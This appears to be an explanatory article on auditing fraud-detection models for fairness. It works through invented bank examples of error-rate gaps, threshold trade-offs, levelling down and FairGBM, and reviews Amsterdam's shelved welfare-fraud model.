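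Corbett-Davies and Goel found such a problem in COMPAS, though between men and women. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applied the same cutoff to both would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released.

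For a fraud model, scores near the threshold matter most. Payments just below it are especially useful because the bank approves them and so can usually learn whether they were fraudulent. Suppose 3% of Group A's payments in this range are fraudulent, but only 1.5% of Group B's. Group B then faces a stricter standard, because the model stops the group's payments at about half the real risk. With 1,000 such payments from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so this 1.5-point gap would be barely statistically significant.

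A model may be calibrated for approved payments but not for declined ones, which score above the threshold. To check its calibration on declined payments, the bank has to release some of them at random, which is worth doing when it can afford to.

Unreported fraud can also distort this comparison. If the real fraud rate just below the threshold is 3% in both groups, but Group B's customers report only 70% of the fraud against them, the bank will measure 2.1% for Group B. The model will wrongly seem to overstate that group's risk.

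Perfect calibration doesn't rule out discrimination, because a bank can produce calibrated scores while ignoring information that would clear honest people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose 1,000 people from one district apply for an account. 900 have a 1% risk of being fraudsters and 100 have a 41% risk, so the average is 5%. A bank that looks only at the district gives everyone a score of 5%. That score is right on average, and it is also calibrated by race if the risks are similar for every race within the district.

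If the bank refuses everyone with a score above 4%, it turns away all 1,000 applicants, including 891 honest people with a risk of 1%. If most of the district's residents belong to a minority, the bank has excluded them without using their race. Careless developers could get the same result by leaving out useful data. The auditor should therefore check whether a model with more information would clear many of the people the current one flags.

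### From a gap to its likely cause

The next table summarizes these checks. Each row compares Group B's results with Group A's, assuming one threshold for both. The causes listed are only the most likely ones, since several can act at once and wrong labels can produce the same results as most of them.

| Group B compared with Group A | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher FPR, higher TPR, similar precision | More fraud in Group B | Compare fraud rates at the same score, and find out why criminals target the group |
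| Higher FPR, higher TPR, lower precision | Scores that overstate Group B's risk, or an extra rule that targets it | Compare fraud rates just below the threshold, and look for genuine payments labeled as fraud |
| Higher FPR, lower TPR | Fraud that is harder to recognise in Group B | Compare how well the model ranks payments in each group, and look for missing or uninformative data |
| Higher FPR, equal TPR, equal precision | More fraud in Group B that is also harder to recognise | Compare FPR at several levels of TPR |
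| Equal FPR, equal TPR, lower precision | Less fraud in Group B, possibly with a stricter standard | Compare fraud rates just below the threshold, and review any rules outside the model |
| Equal TPR, lower value detection rate | Large frauds that the model misses, or a few very large thefts | Cap the amounts and recalculate |
| A gap that changes direction between samples | Too few frauds or customers in one group | Collect more data and report the margin of error |
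| No gap in any metric | Equal treatment, or biases and label errors that cancel out | Check reporting rates, calibration and smaller subgroups |

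## Reducing a gap and what it costs

Once a bank knows the likely cause of a gap, it can choose a remedy, but most remedies improve one family of metrics and worsen the other. The easiest remedy to try is changing the threshold.

### The price of equal false positive rates

In the invented example, the model wrongly declines 0.60% of Group B's genuine payments and 0.30% of Group A's. The bank can equalise these false positive rates (FPRs) by raising Group B's threshold. In the example, this lowers Group B's true positive rate (TPR) from 60% to 48%.

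| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments declined | 1,200 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 160 | 208 |
| FPR | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| TPR | 60% | 48% |
| Precision | 16.7% | 24.2% |
| False omission rate | 0.081% | 0.104% |

The FPR gap closes, but a 12-point gap in TPR opens. Precision, which was the same in both groups, now differs too. Some gap in these metrics is unavoidable because the groups have different fraud rates.

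The bank declines 600 fewer genuine payments but misses 48 more frauds. At £150 each, those frauds cost £7,200, so the change saves money only if a wrongful decline costs more than £12. At the £5 assumed earlier, the change costs more than it saves.

The £12 is an average over the whole change. Of the 648 payments that the bank newly approves, 7.4% are fraudulent, which is above the break-even risk of 3.2%. But the payments just above the old threshold are the least risky of these. If their risk is below 3.2%, a smaller change would be worth making even though the full one isn't.

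### Who should set the price

The break-even price depends on whose losses count. If the bank refunds every fraud and each victim loses only £15 worth of time, the 48 frauds cost customers £720. Customers then benefit from the change if a decline costs them more than £1.20. The bank pays £7,200 in refunds, so if it counted only its own losses, it could reject a change that was good for its customers. Kamalaruban and colleagues warn that better data or modelling can't easily resolve such conflicts, and that somebody has to decide whose objectives come first.

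The bank's fraud team shouldn't set the price alone, since its job is to reduce fraud losses. The bank could ask customers what recent declines cost them, and have a risk committee or regulator approve the figure before anyone sees which policy it would lead to. Members of Group B in particular should have a say, because they would have both fewer declines and more fraud.

People may find it easier to choose between outcomes than to say how much reducing a gap is worth. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* trains a program to decide which simulated card transactions need an extra identity check, and produces a range of policies for people to choose from. The program gains a point for each genuine transaction that succeeds and loses one for each missed fraud or abandoned transaction. It is also trained to treat customers from two continents equally.

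Among policies trained only to score points, those with slightly different scores differed greatly in how equal TPR and precision were between the continents. Policies that prioritized score consistently had less equal precision. These trade-offs would probably differ in size at real banks, because the researchers deliberately made fraud common. The paper gives the overall fraud rate as about 10%, but elsewhere gives rates of 44% for one continent and 73% for the other. All three are far above real rates.

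### Separate thresholds and the law

Separate thresholds for each group work with any model that produces a score, without retraining. They can equalise a chosen error rate exactly on the data used to set them, as Cruz, Belém and colleagues note in *FairGBM* (2022). But the bank needs to know each customer's group at the moment of payment, and it often doesn't have that information.

Separate thresholds for each group are also legally risky. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that laws against direct discrimination prohibit treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. If the bank raises Group B's threshold, it will decline some payments from Group A that it would have approved from Group B with the same score. A customer in Group A could complain about the decline, and one in Group B could complain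 that the bank let through a theft it would have stopped for a customer in Group A.

### Levelling down

After raising Group B's threshold, the bank could make protection equal again by raising Group A's threshold until its TPR also falls to 48%. At that threshold, the model declines 840 of Group A's genuine payments instead of 3,000, but misses 120 more frauds. The extra fraud costs £18,000 and the avoided declines save £10,800, so Group A is £7,200 worse off and nobody in Group B is better off. The FPR gap also reopens, and the model declines honest customers' payments about three and a half times as often in Group B as in Group A.

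Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell use the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Their main objection is that it causes harm with no direct benefit. For example, if a cancer test works better for men, making it miss more men's cancers does not help women.

They also object to the message that levelling down sends. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. People who bring discrimination claims usually want to share in a benefit, not to see everyone lose it. American courts have still repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, though its status in EU law is more complicated.

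Three main arguments support levelling down. Strict egalitarians think that equality is good in itself, even when it benefits nobody. Others accept levelling down when one group has an unjustified advantage in getting something scarce, such as funding for college sports. Levelling down can also pressure people to fix an injustice. For example, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly make a model worse for a company's most profitable customers until the company improved it for everyone else.

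These arguments are weak for fraud detection. Stopping thefts from Group A doesn't prevent the bank from stopping thefts from Group B. Investigators' time is scarce, but moving investigators from Group A's cases to Group B's would help Group B, so it wouldn't be levelling down. A regulator can pressure the bank with a deadline or a fine, without exposing customers to more theft.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum standards for every group instead of requiring equality. A bank might require a TPR of at least 60% and an FPR of at most 0.40% in each group. Group A already meets both standards. Group B can't meet both at any threshold with the current model, because catching 60% of its fraud requires an FPR of 0.60%. The bank would have to improve the model, whereas a rule that required only equal TPR would let it comply by reducing Group A's protection.

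### Removing the protected attribute

Hiding customers' groups from a fraud model doesn't necessarily reduce the gaps between them. In their card audit, Kamalaruban and colleagues trained models with and without the cardholder's gender. Removing it didn't reduce the gaps, probably because other data in the model were correlated with gender. Amsterdam's welfare model also had no direct information on gender or ethnic background, but still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

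In the account-opening experiments by Pombal and colleagues, removing group membership from the model's inputs balanced the error rates when only fraud rates differed between groups, but it widened the FPR gap when fraud was harder to recognise in one group. This is likely because a model given group membership can learn that a warning sign works for one group and not the other. Without it, the model applies the warning sign to everyone, including honest people for whom it means little.

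Even if the bank removes the attribute from the model, it should keep the attribute for audits, because otherwise it can't check whether the removal worked.

### Adding a constraint during training

FairGBM, the method that Cruz, Belém and colleagues developed, builds fairness into the training of a gradient-boosted model. It adds a penalty for unequal error rates to the usual prediction error:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{prediction error} + \sum_i \lambda_i \times (\text{gap}_i - \text{allowed gap}).$$

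After each tree, FairGBM measures the gaps and raises the weight λ on any that are still too large. Equal FPRs are difficult to train for directly because a payment is either flagged or not, and a small change in its score usually doesn't change that. FairGBM therefore uses a smooth approximation of FPR to build the trees and the real FPR to update the weights.

The researchers tested it on real bank account applications, again with an overall FPR of 5%, and aimed for equal FPRs across age groups. In the table, a fairness score of 100% means equal FPRs.

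| Method | Fairness score | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM without a constraint | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Grid search over penalty weights | 98.4% | 23.7% |
| Random search over penalty weights | 84.6% | 37.4% |

Grid search achieved almost perfect equality but caught only about a third as much fraud as FairGBM, so a bank that compared these methods by fairness alone would choose by far the worst fraud detector.

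FairGBM's apparent improvement in both fairness and fraud detection is partly due to how Cruz and colleagues chose the models. For every method, they picked models by a score that gave TPR 75% of the weight and fairness 25%, so the LightGBM models in the table weren't necessarily those that caught the most fraud. When they gave TPR 95% of the weight, FairGBM was still fairer, but the difference in TPR was no longer statistically significant. The fairness constraint therefore seems to have reduced fraud detection little, if at all, on these data. They report TPR only for all applicants together, so their results don't show whether protection became less equal between age groups.

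### Moving gaps and shrinking them

Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, proved in January 2026, also explains why fixing one gap often creates another. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one metric to another, and one that makes the model less accurate increases the weighted sum of the gaps.

In the invented example, raising Group B's threshold changes the sum by only about 0.2%. Before the change, the FPR gap makes up 55% of the sum and the gap in false omission rate 45%. Afterwards, the FPR gap contributes nothing, the gap in false omission rate makes up 71%, and the new precision gap adds 33%. The TPR gap now runs in the opposite direction and subtracts 4%.

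Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from two fairness toolkits on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and increase the total gap. When they instead gave the models more information about each defendant, accuracy improved and the total gap fell. They also used data on income, credit and bank marketing, but none on fraud.

Requiring several metrics to match at once can involve a large trade-off with accuracy. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method that simultaneously keeps the gaps in TPR, precision and false omission rate within chosen limits. The paper reports a 21 percent trade-off between accuracy and fairness in one experiment.

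More useful information about the worse-served group is therefore the most promising remedy, and the only one here that reliably improves both protection and service. Suppose new data helped the model tell fraud from genuine payments in Group B, raising TPR from 60% to 65% and lowering FPR from 0.60% to 0.40%. The model would catch 20 more frauds and decline about 400 fewer genuine payments. Gaps with Group A would remain, but Group B would be better protected and better served, and Group A would be no worse off.

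The right data depend on why the model performs badly. If a group's customers often change phone numbers, how long they have had a number is of little use to the bank, and their history of paying the same shops may be more informative. Collecting such data costs money, and customers may reasonably object to giving up more privacy to get the same service as everyone else. More information doesn't guarantee that every gap will shrink. In Elzayn and Goldin's tests, the relative sizes of the gaps changed even as their total fell.

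### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam tried to correct its welfare-fraud model before using it on real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, measured as a share of all applicants in each group.

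The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applications that didn't deserve investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data.

On the earlier applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

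But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the correction had side effects. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Honest full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than other honest applicants, and that gap grew too.

The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and some of the gaps reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it that November.

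The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low, since more than half of the training applications deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real ones. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. It may be partly due to chance, since three months of applications is a fairly small sample, or the applicants may have differed from those of two years earlier.

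Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. One failed pilot can't answer that question, but it is good evidence that equal error rates on old data may not hold in live use.

### What to monitor after a change

Criminals also respond to fraud models. Pombal and colleagues warn that a pattern of fraud in the training data can quickly become obsolete. If thieves notice that stolen cards from Group B now work more often, they may use more of them. Suppose that after the bank raises Group B's threshold, attacks on the group rise from 400 to 500. With TPR still at 48%, the model would miss 260 frauds. That is 100 more than before the change, compared with 48 more if attacks had stayed at 400. A wrongful decline would then have to cost £25, not £12, for the change to be worthwhile. The bank couldn't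 detect this problem from TPR alone, so it should also track the number of attacks and missed frauds in each group.

The bank will be able to measure the fall in FPR before the fall in TPR. If the example covers a year, Group B has about 50,000 genuine payments in three months, enough to confirm that FPR has halved. But it has only about 100 frauds, so the margin of error on the change in TPR is about 11 percentage points, and the expected fall of 12 points would be barely detectable. Reports of missed fraud also take weeks to arrive. The bank should decide in advance how much extra fraud it will accept, and not treat an early improvement in FPR as proof that the change has worked.

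Whether a model looks fair also depends on the period over which the bank calculates the metrics. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* points out that equality over a long period doesn't guarantee equality within shorter parts of it. A model could decline too many of Group B's payments for six months and too few for the next six, and still look fair over the year. Monthly figures would show this for FPR, but the bank may need a whole year of data to measure TPR for a small group.

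The bank should also monitor groups it wasn't trying to help, as the experience of parents in Amsterdam shows. It should keep the old model running in the background on the same payments to tell whether a new gap comes from the change or from a shift in fraud. Amsterdam couldn't make this comparison during its pilot because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection.
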